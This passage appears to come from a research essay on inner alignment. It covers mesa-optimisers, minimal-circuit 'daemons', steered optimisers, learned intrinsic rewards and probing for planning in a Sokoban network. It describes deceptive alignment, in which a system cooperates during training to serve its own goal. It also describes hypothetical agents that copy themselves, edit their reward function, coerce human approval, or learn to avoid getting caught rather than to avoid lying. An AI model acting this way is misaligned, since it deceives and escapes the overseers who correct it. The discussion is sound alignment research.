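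Demski also stated the main reason for worrying less about controllers. A searcher can work out how to achieve a goal that nobody trained it for, but it's harder to see why a network would memorise highly effective strategies for such a goal. He answered that realistic networks compress their strategies into simpler rules instead of storing lookup tables, and a simple rule can fit the training examples and then go wrong elsewhere. He also expected such rules to include the pursuit of harmful intermediate aims, because effective strategies often involve them. This explains how a controller could go wrong, but it doesn't show that its errors would all serve the same purpose.

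An explicitly represented objective could give them one. Consider a heating controller that sets its power by the formula

$$P = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{outside}})$$

where $T^*$ is the target temperature and $k$ is how much power the house needs for each degree of difference. Here $k$ is knowledge about the world and $T^*$ is the goal. Suppose that $k$ is 0.1 kilowatts per degree and the owner wants 20 degrees. If the controller has a target of 25 instead, it uses half a kilowatt too much in all weathers. A controller that reads its settings from a table with one wrong entry makes a mistake only on the days that use the entry. One bad rule in a system without a goal gives little reason to expect other bad rules that push in the same direction.

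Demski's account of deception relies on the same separation between a system's goal and its knowledge. Training can raise such a system's score by improving its knowledge without changing its goal. Once the system knows enough about its training, it can infer that cooperating for now serves its own goal. A system without this separation is less likely to develop this kind of deception.

But a system can have a goal separate from its knowledge without searching. The heating controller and the system that uses calculus to find $x$ both combine a goal with knowledge, and neither compares options. Demski made this point in reply to those who thought search was essential. It refutes the claim that only searchers can have a misaligned goal, but it doesn't show that non-searchers are likely to deceive anyone. Deceptive alignment requires more than a separate goal, and nobody in the discussion described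 how a formula could meet the other requirements, such as knowledge of its own training.

Demski suspected that goals might be even less reliable in systems that don't search. A goal is useful to such a system only if it makes the problem easier, and a goal that simply restates what the designers want may not do that. Designers face the same trade-off when they reward an agent for each move towards a square as well as for reaching it. The extra reward speeds up training, but the agent may pursue the wrong thing.

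One commenter argued that a system can be systematically misaligned without an explicit objective, because a single value can be spread across many interlocking heuristics that together have almost the same effect. People do something like this when they want to act on a value without being seen to hold it. The commenter conceded that a value stored this way might generalise less easily. Adam Shimi, whose view was closer to Demski's, thought that very competent pursuit of a complex goal requires some internal representation of the goal, though not necessarily a search. Demski concluded that explicit goals might be easiest to build a theory around, but that the theory should still aim to prevent misaligned control in general.

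### Removing search by limiting computation

If search were the source of the danger, limiting computation should remove it. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning an agent that performs the task only because doing so serves its own ends. Demski discussed this question in 2020. Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimiser" after Christiano's post, partly to replace "daemon", which they thought had anthropomorphic connotations.

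Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. Suppose a daemon uses 2,000 gates to reason about whether to predict well, always concludes that it should, and then uses 10,000 gates to make the prediction. A circuit that only makes the prediction is smaller, and it has no step at which it could decide to predict badly. This argument is hard to turn into a proof, because "daemon" has no precise definition and a daemon's reasoning could be tangled up with the useful computation or even hidden by encryption. In that case no efficient procedure can turn the daemon's circuit into the smaller one, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that a smaller circuit exists.

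Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, proposed a counterexample. A player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games and uses the predictions to choose replies. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, so during training it imitates a different agent, chosen so that the best reply to that agent is as easy as possible to defeat. The smallest accurate predictor contains a copy of the imitated agent, so the player wins in training but loses afterwards.

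Demski classed this example as a controller, while Kosoy thought it presumably involved search. Who was right may not matter for the question of danger. Suppose an opponent in rock, paper, scissors always plays rock in training. The smallest circuit that predicts the opponent just outputs "rock", so the player learns to reply with paper and loses when the opponent later switches to scissors. The opponent did all the planning, and the circuit passed on the harm without doing any search. This supports the view that only how behaviour generalises matters, but the example works only because the environment contains an adversary who anticipates how the player trains. It is little evidence about whether a small circuit would develop aims of its own.

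Hubinger's counterexample, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), is a better test of that. A problem may require the circuit to learn as it runs, for instance by finding a model that fits a few examples and using it to make a prediction. The size limit applies to the outer circuit and doesn't ensure that the model it finds is safe. A penalty on computation could therefore prevent a daemon at one level while allowing one at the next.

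A later commenter questioned whether the problem here was the pressure towards small circuits rather than the unsafe inner search. If the designers had a safe and competitive search method, the circuit could use it for its own inner search. An evaluator who understood the reasons for the method would trust its predictions more, so training would favour circuits that used it. The commenter called it totally unclear whether this could work, but thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's example shouldn't deter researchers from limiting computation.

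Christiano didn't think minimal circuits mattered much in themselves, because almost all realistic training favours simple models, for instance by reusing the same weights in many places. A search procedure can be short to describe but slow to run, so ordinary training may favour search in cases where a limit on circuit size would discourage it.

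## Where an inner learner's reward comes from

The arguments about search and circuit size assume that training discovers the inner algorithm. Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, described the possibility that programmers write it themselves. His steered optimiser is a program that learns about the world, makes plans and acts on them, while a second program monitors it and sends it rewards for as long as the system runs. The programmers know where the reward comes from, but it remains unclear which goals the learner will form from it.

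### A learner that programmers write

Byrnes argued that future AI systems are at least as likely to be steered optimisers as mesa-optimisers, and that both kinds have an inner alignment problem. The two kinds differ in the following ways.

| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the inner algorithm | Training finds it | Programmers write it |
| Work of the outer layer | Runs the model, scores it and changes its weights | Watches the learner as it runs and sends it rewards |
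| Training episodes | Probably millions | Perhaps only one |
| How well people understand the inner layer | Poorly throughout | Well at first, then less as it learns |
| What the inner layer pursues | Unknown, and possibly nothing | Goals it formed from its rewards, though nobody knows exactly which |

The programmers who write the learner can't also write its goal, because the learner builds its picture of the world from scratch, by finding patterns in its input and then patterns among those patterns. If they want it to make paperclips, they can't refer to the concept of a paperclip, because the code doesn't contain one. They have to let the system run until it forms the concept, and then use rewards to turn the concept into a goal. They might send a reward whenever a counter on a production line registers a paperclip. The learner may end up with the goal of making paperclips, raising the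 number on the counter, or getting the reward itself. All three goals lead to the same behaviour until the learner finds a way to advance the counter without making a paperclip.

In Byrnes's rough account of the human brain, the subcortex, which lies beneath the brain's outer layer, sends rewards to the neocortex, the part of the outer layer that learns and plans. When someone tries a new food and finds it delicious, the subcortex has sent such a reward. The person now has a new goal, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get the food again. Rewards can also fail to steer people's goals. Byrnes imagines an alien who wants people to take a certain drug and therefore designs their brains to find it rewarding. People who understand how addiction works may refuse to try the drug, so the reward never changes their goals.

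The brain also fits the other column of the table, because evolution searched over designs for the whole brain, including the subcortex that steers learning. The two scenarios are therefore compatible, since a search can produce the reward system and the learner that receives the reward can then form its own goals.

Byrnes has good reason to take the hand-written case seriously. The tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was written by its programmers, not discovered by a general-purpose network trained on Go. Byrnes doubts that an inner optimiser good enough to compete with hand-written ones will develop spontaneously. The bandit experiments partly support him, since Duan and colleagues' network fell behind the hand-designed methods on the longest task. But the experiments also show that training can produce useful inner learners when the tasks are simple enough, so his doubt applies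 to higher levels of ability.

A reader of Byrnes's later work asked whether a second learner might still appear inside the part of the system that learns. Byrnes agreed that it could in principle, if that part could perform arbitrary computations. In practice, he expected programmers to build it for a narrow job, such as updating a model of the world and answering queries about it. This is plausible for some designs, but a large transformer used as the world model can run learning algorithms in its activations, so writing the outer learner by hand doesn't guarantee that it will be the only learner.

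### The hermit who writes clever phrases

Byrnes discussed the same subject in the comments under the post about Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper on meta-reinforcement learning. Another commenter asked whether the main difference between the two scenarios was that a steered optimiser keeps receiving reward, which would limit the algorithms that could develop inside it. Byrnes said this was part of the difference. The commenter then pointed out that Wang and colleagues' network had kept learning after the outer layer's reward stopped, and wondered how much human thought gets any feedback from dopamine. That network still received reward as an input, but the question about human thought is a good one.

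Byrnes replied that almost every thought he has wins out because the brain predicts more reward from it than from the alternatives. Only a tiny fraction of those predictions are ever checked against a reward from outside the neocortex. The subcortex can detect pain, but it can't judge whether a phrase is clever, because it doesn't understand language. The neocortex can learn that clever phrases tend to bring social approval, which the subcortex does reward, and start to treat them as desirable in themselves. A writer whose phrases never impress anyone may eventually stop trying, but a hermit working on a book might treat clever phrases as an important goal for years without any outside feedback.

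The prediction error formula shows how this can happen without an internal reward in the strict sense. Suppose a comedian expects a joke to earn applause worth 10, and nobody laughs. If each night's silence reduces the estimate by a tenth of its current value, it falls below 5 in seven nights. The hermit expects applause only when the book comes out. Without discounting, the hermit's value estimate is 10 today and 10 tomorrow, so the prediction error is $0 + 10 - 10 = 0$, and the estimate doesn't change until the book appears and readers ignore it. A prediction of outside reward can therefore guide behaviour for years before anything happens to correct it.

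In his more recent essay *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he now thinks that people can get a real reward merely by thinking. A reward system can easily punish the sight of a large spider, but it can't directly detect a spider that is nearby and out of view. If it punished only the sight, people would learn to avoid the punishment by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a predictor that feeds into the reward system, so that believing a spider is near also produces a negative reward. In the same way, a person can get a faint version of the pleasure of approval by imagining an admiring friend, and he guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. If he is right, the hermit may be getting small rewards from imagining readers.

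### Byrnes's current view of the problem

Byrnes now describes the danger mainly as a gap between a reward function and a value function. In the systems he has in mind, a planner judges possible actions using the learned value function, and the reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has acted. The two normally grow closer with experience, but they can differ greatly for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. If the plan is to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward function, a correction afterwards comes too late. His example is people with an alcohol problem who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They are changing their own future rewards to match what they value now.

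*Reward Function Design* explains why making the value function match the reward more closely is also dangerous. Programmers are unlikely to write a perfect reward function, and an agent that predicts it accurately will also predict the rewards available from the function's mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the formula, the agent may work out that it can force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Programmers could stop updating the agent's goals before those goals fit the reward this closely, but the agent would then keep whatever goals it had formed by that point. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

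He also thinks the usual kind of reward function has a systematic flaw. It depends only on what the agent visibly does, so a penalty for lying works out the same as a penalty for getting caught, and he thinks the agent will learn to avoid getting caught. This prediction is stronger than his general argument needs. The rewards fit both the goal of not lying and the goal of not getting caught, but as he says himself, an agent's goals needn't match its rewards exactly, and an agent that learned early to avoid lying altogether might keep that goal. Still, a reward that arrives steadily and seems sensible could plausibly produce a goal nobody wanted in this way.

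Most language models in public use don't receive rewards as they work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers may use feedback from users to train the next version, but the version people are talking to doesn't learn from them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes predicts that the field will eventually return to reinforcement-learning agents, and he counts Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver among those who agree. He also argues, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, that copying people's behaviour won't teach a model to keep learning indefinitely. If programmers gave a language model that ability by repeatedly collecting new data and running gradient descent on it, he says, the learning would come from their code. But the transformers that reproduced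 a reinforcement-learning algorithm from its records show that imitation can produce some learning, at least on tasks similar to those in the records.

A system that learned on the job would get its rewards from whatever job it was doing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how jobs change people. Employees who earn more for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and negotiators often get better at manipulating others. The essay cites an experiment by a different Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student do homework without obvious signs that an AI had written it. The designers of such a system write the learning algorithm, but its users influence which goals it learns.

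### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

So far the designers have wanted the agent to pursue what they reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked whether the best reward for a learner might differ from its designer's measure of success. They put the question in evolutionary terms, with reproductive success as the measure, and pointed out that an animal's rewards all come from inside its body.

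Their definition is simple. Let $A$ be a learning agent, $\mathcal{R}_A$ the set of reward functions it could have, and $\mathcal{E}$ the range of environments it might live in. The agent learns from some reward function $r$ over its lifetime, which produces a history $h$, and a separate fitness function $F$ scores that history. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

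$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}} \big[ F(h) \big], \qquad h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle$$

The agent tries to maximise $r$, not $F$, which matters only for choosing $r$. If an engineer replaces evolution, $F$ becomes the external return, and finding the best internal reward becomes part of designing the agent.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world of 36 squares with barriers. In one experiment, food was always available in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each time step when it wasn't hungry, and drinking added nothing. However, a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The food and water changed corners from one lifetime to the next, and the agent had 75,000 steps to learn where they were and what to do about it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to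 each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best of them:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward function penalised thirst in a hungry agent, so the agent learned to go back and forth between the food and the water. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also included such a penalty. The best penalty was 0.04, and agents with a much larger one drank so often that they had too little time to eat.

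The third row appears to reward the agent for being thirsty after a meal, but Singh and colleagues ignored this part of the function because the agent spent so little time in those states. We should be careful about reading goals into any reward function that a search has produced, since some of its numbers may be there only because they did no harm.

In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes and escaped if the agent didn't eat it immediately after opening a box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening a box mildly attractive in itself, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. An agent whose reward depended only on fitness got no reward for opening boxes during the first half, so it had to start learning when food appeared.

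These results also help separate reward from value. The reward functions captured facts that held in every lifetime, such as the usefulness of water, while the value estimates captured facts about one lifetime, such as which corner the water was in. An agent with a fitness-based reward could in principle learn that water is valuable because it makes eating possible, but it would have to relearn this in every lifetime.

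### Which limits make a separate reward useful

The reward for water was useful because the agent had to learn everything in a limited time. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that this was one case of a general rule that a separate internal reward can compensate for an agent's limits, and that less limited agents have less to gain from one.

A designer who can choose any reward function can choose the external reward, so by definition this freedom can't make the best available agent worse. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent with no limits would gain nothing. In their formal set-up, "no limits" means that the designer can pick any possible rule for turning histories into actions. The conjecture is then also true by definition, because one of those rules already gets the highest possible external return. Only experiments can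 show how much a limited agent gains in practice.

In most of their experiments a simulated bird looks for worms, and the external reward is 1 for each worm it eats. The first used three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. As soon as the bird ate it, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the worm was too far away, every plan looked equally worthless and the bird wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for doing things the bird hadn't done recently:

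$$R_I = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action from one step ago earns no bonus, while repeating one from ten steps ago earns $0.9\,\beta_c$. The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ set how much food and variety add to the bird's reward. Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

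The variety bonus made the bird explore the corridors systematically instead of wandering. It did not help a bird that could not plan, since that bird acted at random whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead didn't need the bonus, because it could always find a route to the worm. For birds with planning depths in between, the benefit was large, and in some cases the internal reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

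Three further experiments tested other limits. In the first, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until they were on the same square, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. In the second, it couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model of the world couldn't represent the fan's effect correctly. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

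| Agent's limit | Random actions | External reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see or remember where worms might be | 6.0 | 0.0086 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Can't model the fan correctly | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent in the first row keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two rows, it is the best of the agents that avoid the difficult squares. In the first experiment, a bird trying to maximise the external reward, the number of worms it ate, got fewer than two in 200,000 steps, while one acting at random got about 1,200. The best internal reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to variety as to food, and led the bird to eat about 14,900 worms.

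In the dark room, the bird with the external reward kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward included a penalty for places where the bird's model had recently been wrong, so the bird with that reward took the longer way round. The same reward worked almost as well in the world with the fan, where it led the bird to eat 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. An internal reward can therefore be useful outside the environment it was chosen for, at least when the new environment exposes a similar weakness.

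Sorg and colleagues also used a standard test problem in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The external reward is −1 for every step before it succeeds. The best internal reward they found was about $-0.1 + h$, where $h$ is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. The agent learned faster with this reward at every setting of its value estimate except the coarsest.

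An agent skilled enough to hold the tip just below the line could exploit this last reward. It would receive almost 0.4 on every step it stayed there, whereas reaching the line would end the attempt and the rewards. The formula worked because the agent that used it wasn't skilled enough to do this. So an internal reward tuned to an agent's limits may become harmful when those limits disappear.

All of these experiments give reasons for an internal reward beyond Demski's suggestion that the external one may be too sparse to learn from quickly. The bird in the corridors can never stop exploring, because the food keeps moving, so its variety bonus is permanently useful. But Sorg and colleagues chose the terms of each reward function to suit the limit they were studying, and the search set only two or three weights. Their results show that a designer can find a useful internal reward, but not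 whether gradient descent would produce the terms on its own.

### Learning the reward function

Later researchers replaced the hand-picked ingredients with a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained an agent on a weighted sum of the external reward and a learned one, and tested the method on 15 video games. To see what the reward network had learned, they froze it and recorded its output over 100,000 steps of play. The learned reward for most actions varied with the situation, so the network hadn't just learned to favour certain actions.

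Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a reward function over many lifetimes. An agent starts each lifetime with a new task and a policy with random weights $\theta$. It learns by an ordinary policy-gradient method, but only from the internal reward, which a recurrent network with weights $\eta$ computes from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far. An outer process adjusts $\eta$ to raise the external return over the whole lifetime. At the end of each lifetime, the policy is discarded and only the reward function carries over to the next.

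The outer process has to work out how a small change in the reward would have affected the agent's success:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{life}}_t \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \,\right]$$

The last factor measures how a small change in the reward function would have changed the policy's weights. The middle factor measures how those weights affect the chance of the action the agent took, and $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the external return from that action until the end of the lifetime. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, which is too many to trace through. Zheng and colleagues traced the effect through five updates at a time and used a value estimate for the rest of the lifetime.

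In one task, the agent could go to one of three objects, A, B or C, in each of the 50 episodes of a lifetime. The external rewards were set at random at the start of the lifetime, between −1 and 1 for A, −0.5 and 0 for B, and 0 and 0.5 for C. Always choosing C would earn an average of 0.25 per episode, while always choosing the better of A and C would earn about 0.40, so the agent benefits from trying both. The learned reward function led the agent to A in one early episode and to C in another, then rewarded it for returning to whichever had been better. It discouraged B throughout. The reward network could retain information from one episode to the next, whereas the policy could do so only through changes to its weights.

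In another task, the internal reward disagreed more clearly with the external one. Objects A and C were worth 1 and −1, and their values swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward function began to give a negative reward for choosing the object that was still the best. This weakened the agent's habit, so it adapted faster after the swap. If the values never swapped, the same internal reward would make the agent waver for no benefit.

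Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with recurrent networks that they trained using Duan and colleagues' method, with no separate reward function. The recurrent networks did better at first because they had already learned how to move around, while the other agents started each lifetime with a random policy and had to learn everything from the internal reward. Eventually the other agents did about as well. The learned reward function had an advantage when Zheng and colleagues changed the agent. When they reversed the effects of the movement controls, the recurrent network did poorly, but a new agent could still learn from the old reward function. So could agents with four extra diagonal moves and agents that used a different learning algorithm. The reward function rewarded agents for where they went, and each agent could learn how to get there with the controls it had.

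In the original environment, an inner learner without a built-in internal reward beat one that had it. The separate reward was useful mainly because it could be given to a different agent, which may never be necessary for a network with fixed controls. There is therefore no obvious reason for training to divide a network into a learner and a reward function when only performance on the usual tasks is measured.

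In every experiment from Singh and colleagues' food and water experiment to Zheng and colleagues' experiment with swapping objects, the researchers built the internal reward into the system. They wrote the inner learning algorithm, gave it a reward input, and either searched for a reward function or trained one. Zheng and colleagues note that their system is a special case of the recurrent network, with its parts separated. An ordinary recurrent network could therefore learn to contain the same parts, but its training doesn't require them. Researchers have reported reward-like signals in networks that weren't given an internal reward, but we can't estimate how often this happens from experiments where the reward was built in.

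### A maze with clicks

The maze with ten forks, which illustrated Demski's point about sparse reward, also shows why good performance leaves the question open. Suppose a recurrent network gets 20 attempts at the maze per lifetime, and the designers draw a new set of correct turns for each lifetime. The network makes all ten choices in each attempt, even after a mistake. At the end of the attempt, it sees an external reward of 1 if all ten turns were correct and 0 otherwise. Its weights don't change within a lifetime.

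With 1,024 possible routes, even a network that never repeats a failed route has only about a 2% chance of finding the right one in a lifetime of 20 attempts. If it keeps using the right route after finding it, it averages about 0.2 successes per lifetime.

Now suppose the network receives a click after each correct turn. A turn without a click must have been wrong, so one attempt reveals the whole route and the other 19 succeed. The clicks raise the average from 0.2 successes to about 19, so training will strongly favour a network that uses them.

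A network could do this in at least two ways. It might compute an internal reward of 1 for each click and run a simple learning algorithm that repeats whatever earned that reward. Or it might have no internal reward and use clicks as evidence about which turns lead to the external reward it is shown at the end. Both methods get 19 successes, so gradient descent wouldn't favour either based on score, though one might be easier to find or take up less of the network.

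The designers then freeze the weights permanently and make the clicks follow wrong turns. The first network learns which turns click in one attempt, and takes all ten of them on every later attempt. It collects ten clicks per attempt and an external score of zero, unless its first guess was right.

The second network also begins by following the clicks. On the second attempt it hears ten clicks, which should guarantee success, but sees a reward of 0. Suppose it starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 that the clicks have reversed their meaning, and allows a 1% chance that the display is wrong. A displayed 0 is certain if the clicks are reversed and has a 1% chance if they are not, so each attempt like this multiplies the odds of a reversal by 100. The odds rise to 1 to 10 after the second attempt and 10 to 1 after the third. On the fourth attempt the network takes the opposite turns, and it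 succeeds on all 17 remaining attempts.

The second network recovers only because it assigned some probability to a reversal. If the clicks were reliable throughout training, a network that assigned a reversal zero probability would have scored just as well, and it would go on following the clicks forever. So would a network that had only stored the rule "repeat a turn that clicked and change one that didn't". A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that clicks are the network's reward. Recovery is much better evidence that clicks aren't a fixed reward, but it doesn't rule out every kind of internal reward. A reward function like the one Zheng and colleagues trained, which takes the external reward as an input, could learn to penalise clicks when they stopped leading to success.

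The designers can address this by reversing the clicks in some training lifetimes. If they reverse them in a tenth of lifetimes, a network with a fixed reward for clicks averages about 17.1 successes. A network that notices the reversal after one failed attempt gets 18 successes in the reversed lifetimes and 19 in the others, an average of 18.9. If they reverse the clicks in only one lifetime in a hundred, the difference shrinks from 1.8 successes to 0.18. If they never reverse them, the two networks do equally well, so training doesn't favour either.

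## Whether trained networks search

In the maze with clicks, a network can get an almost perfect score by following a stored rule, without considering a second route. Other tasks leave less room for stored rules. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues expected hard, varied tasks to favour search even if nobody built it in, based on arguments about training effort and compression.

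Rohin Shah expected trained networks to use efficient heuristics rather than search. Search uses computation on options that it then rejects, and he thought training would select strongly for efficiency. He also doubted that capable systems would divide neatly into an objective and a set of abilities, since people don't.

Ivan Vendrov made an efficiency argument against inner search in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Gradient descent only weakly prefers short descriptions, so it wouldn't strongly favour a search procedure even if that were a short description of a good policy. It also works on a network with a fixed amount of computation, so any layers that run a search can't be used to run a better policy directly. On a scale from depth-first search to a thermostat, Vendrov expected gradient descent to produce something nearer the thermostat. He limited the argument to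 search and allowed that a network might learn other kinds of inner optimisation, such as a few steps of gradient descent.

Part of this disagreement was about what "search" means. A commenter on Vendrov's essay used it for any general method of solving a broad class of problems, and regarded trying options one by one as the crudest version. Vendrov replied that this definition would include the standard procedure for solving simultaneous equations, which calculates the answer without considering any alternatives. Vendrov's usage is closer to Demski's "selection", which requires evaluating a set of options and choosing among them.

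### A game designed to defeat heuristics

Shah once claimed that heuristics alone were enough for any level of performance. A commenter answered with a two-player game that starts from an empty string of characters. On each turn a player adds A or B to the end, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns the result into a new string. The first player wins if the string after ten turns begins with a 1 in binary. Changing one letter changes the scrambled string unpredictably, so nothing about a position shows who is ahead. Ten turns with two choices each give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, lines of play, and there seems to be no way to choose good moves without calculating them.

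Memory is the one substitute for search, and it works because the game always starts from the same string. One of the players must have a winning strategy, and storing it takes at most 62 moves. If the second player has it, that player needs a stored move for each of 2 possible strings on the first reply, then for 4, 8, 16 and 32 on later replies, because the strategy fixes that player's own earlier moves.

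The commenter also suggested a one-player version with a random starting string, so memorising won't work. Random play wins half the time. A player who checks both letters before choosing the last one wins three times in four. Looking ahead over the last three turns gives the player eight possible endings, and the probability that at least one of them wins is $1 - (1/2)^8$, or 99.6%. This version does need search, but 14 calculations are nearly always enough.

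Shah accepted the example and said he had meant "realistic" tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. The game is also a poor guide to what training will produce. A network must learn to compute SHA-256 before it can look ahead in the game, and an almost correct copy of SHA-256 is useless, so gradient descent would be unable to learn it through small improvements.

Another commenter described a child learning logic puzzles. At first she used trial and error and often had to backtrack. Then she began to recognise solutions earlier, sometimes at a glance, but she went back to trial and error when she reached a harder level. If networks are similar, both predictions could be true of the same network at different times.

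Skilled play doesn't show whether a network is searching. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well without any built-in search. One participant in these discussions doubted that they searched internally but couldn't rule it out. Behaviour in the two-step task was ambiguous in the same way, so researchers had to look inside a network to find out.

### From chess to Sokoban

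In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that the chess study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Look-ahead alone isn't selection, because a player can foresee the opponent's reply and prepare an answer without comparing that line with any other.

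Later work went further on a simpler game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network architecture in 2019. It has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. Guez and colleagues gave it no search procedure or model of the game, and trained it with a model-free algorithm. They argued that it planned, partly because it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move.

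Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for plans using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, with the weights trained to predict some fact. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed where the boxes and the agent would go.

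A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations. If $g$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ the probe's weights for direction $k$, the probe's score for that direction and the edit are

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g, \qquad g' = g + w_k$$

Adding $w_k$ raises the score for direction $k$. The experiment tested this on 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. Each edit added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits that used random directions of similar size.

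| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked nearly a third of the time in most cases, so some of the successes may come from merely disturbing the network. The remaining difference is large, especially in the third layer.

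Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a similar test on much harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan produced the intended change of direction 49.3% of the time. Edits often failed when the new push would have trapped a box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions. When they forced a bad plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

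These experiments establish that the network has a plan and acts on it, but not that it chose the plan from several. A network that considered only one plan would also follow that plan if someone altered it, and would correct course once the plan was restored. Demski's account of control covers all of this behaviour.

### What extra computation gained

Both groups gave the network thinking steps, in which it sees the opening position repeatedly and can't move. Bush and colleagues gave it five, or 15 extra runs through its layers, and found that the plan they decoded matched the agent's later actions steadily better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate declined slightly after 16. Levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, going without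 them led it to push the first box onto its target about four steps too early, and it often blocked the rest.

The network had also learnt to give itself extra time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Finishing a level earned 10, so a four-step circle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. During these circles, the decoded plan improved by 0.96 points per step on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

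More time would help both a network that compares many plans and one that keeps repairing a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore defined search separately, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They saw it drop one plan for another, but found no sign that it held two plans at once and no mechanism for choosing between them.

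They had two further reasons, neither of them strong. First, they couldn't find a value attached to each plan, but the network might have stored these values in a form their probes couldn't read. Second, the number of thinking steps a level needed didn't match the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. But A\* examines positions one at a time, while this network updates every square at once. If it searched many routes in parallel, its thinking time would depend on the length of the right route rather than the number of wrong ones, which would fit the finding about longer solutions.

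### How the network builds and chooses a route

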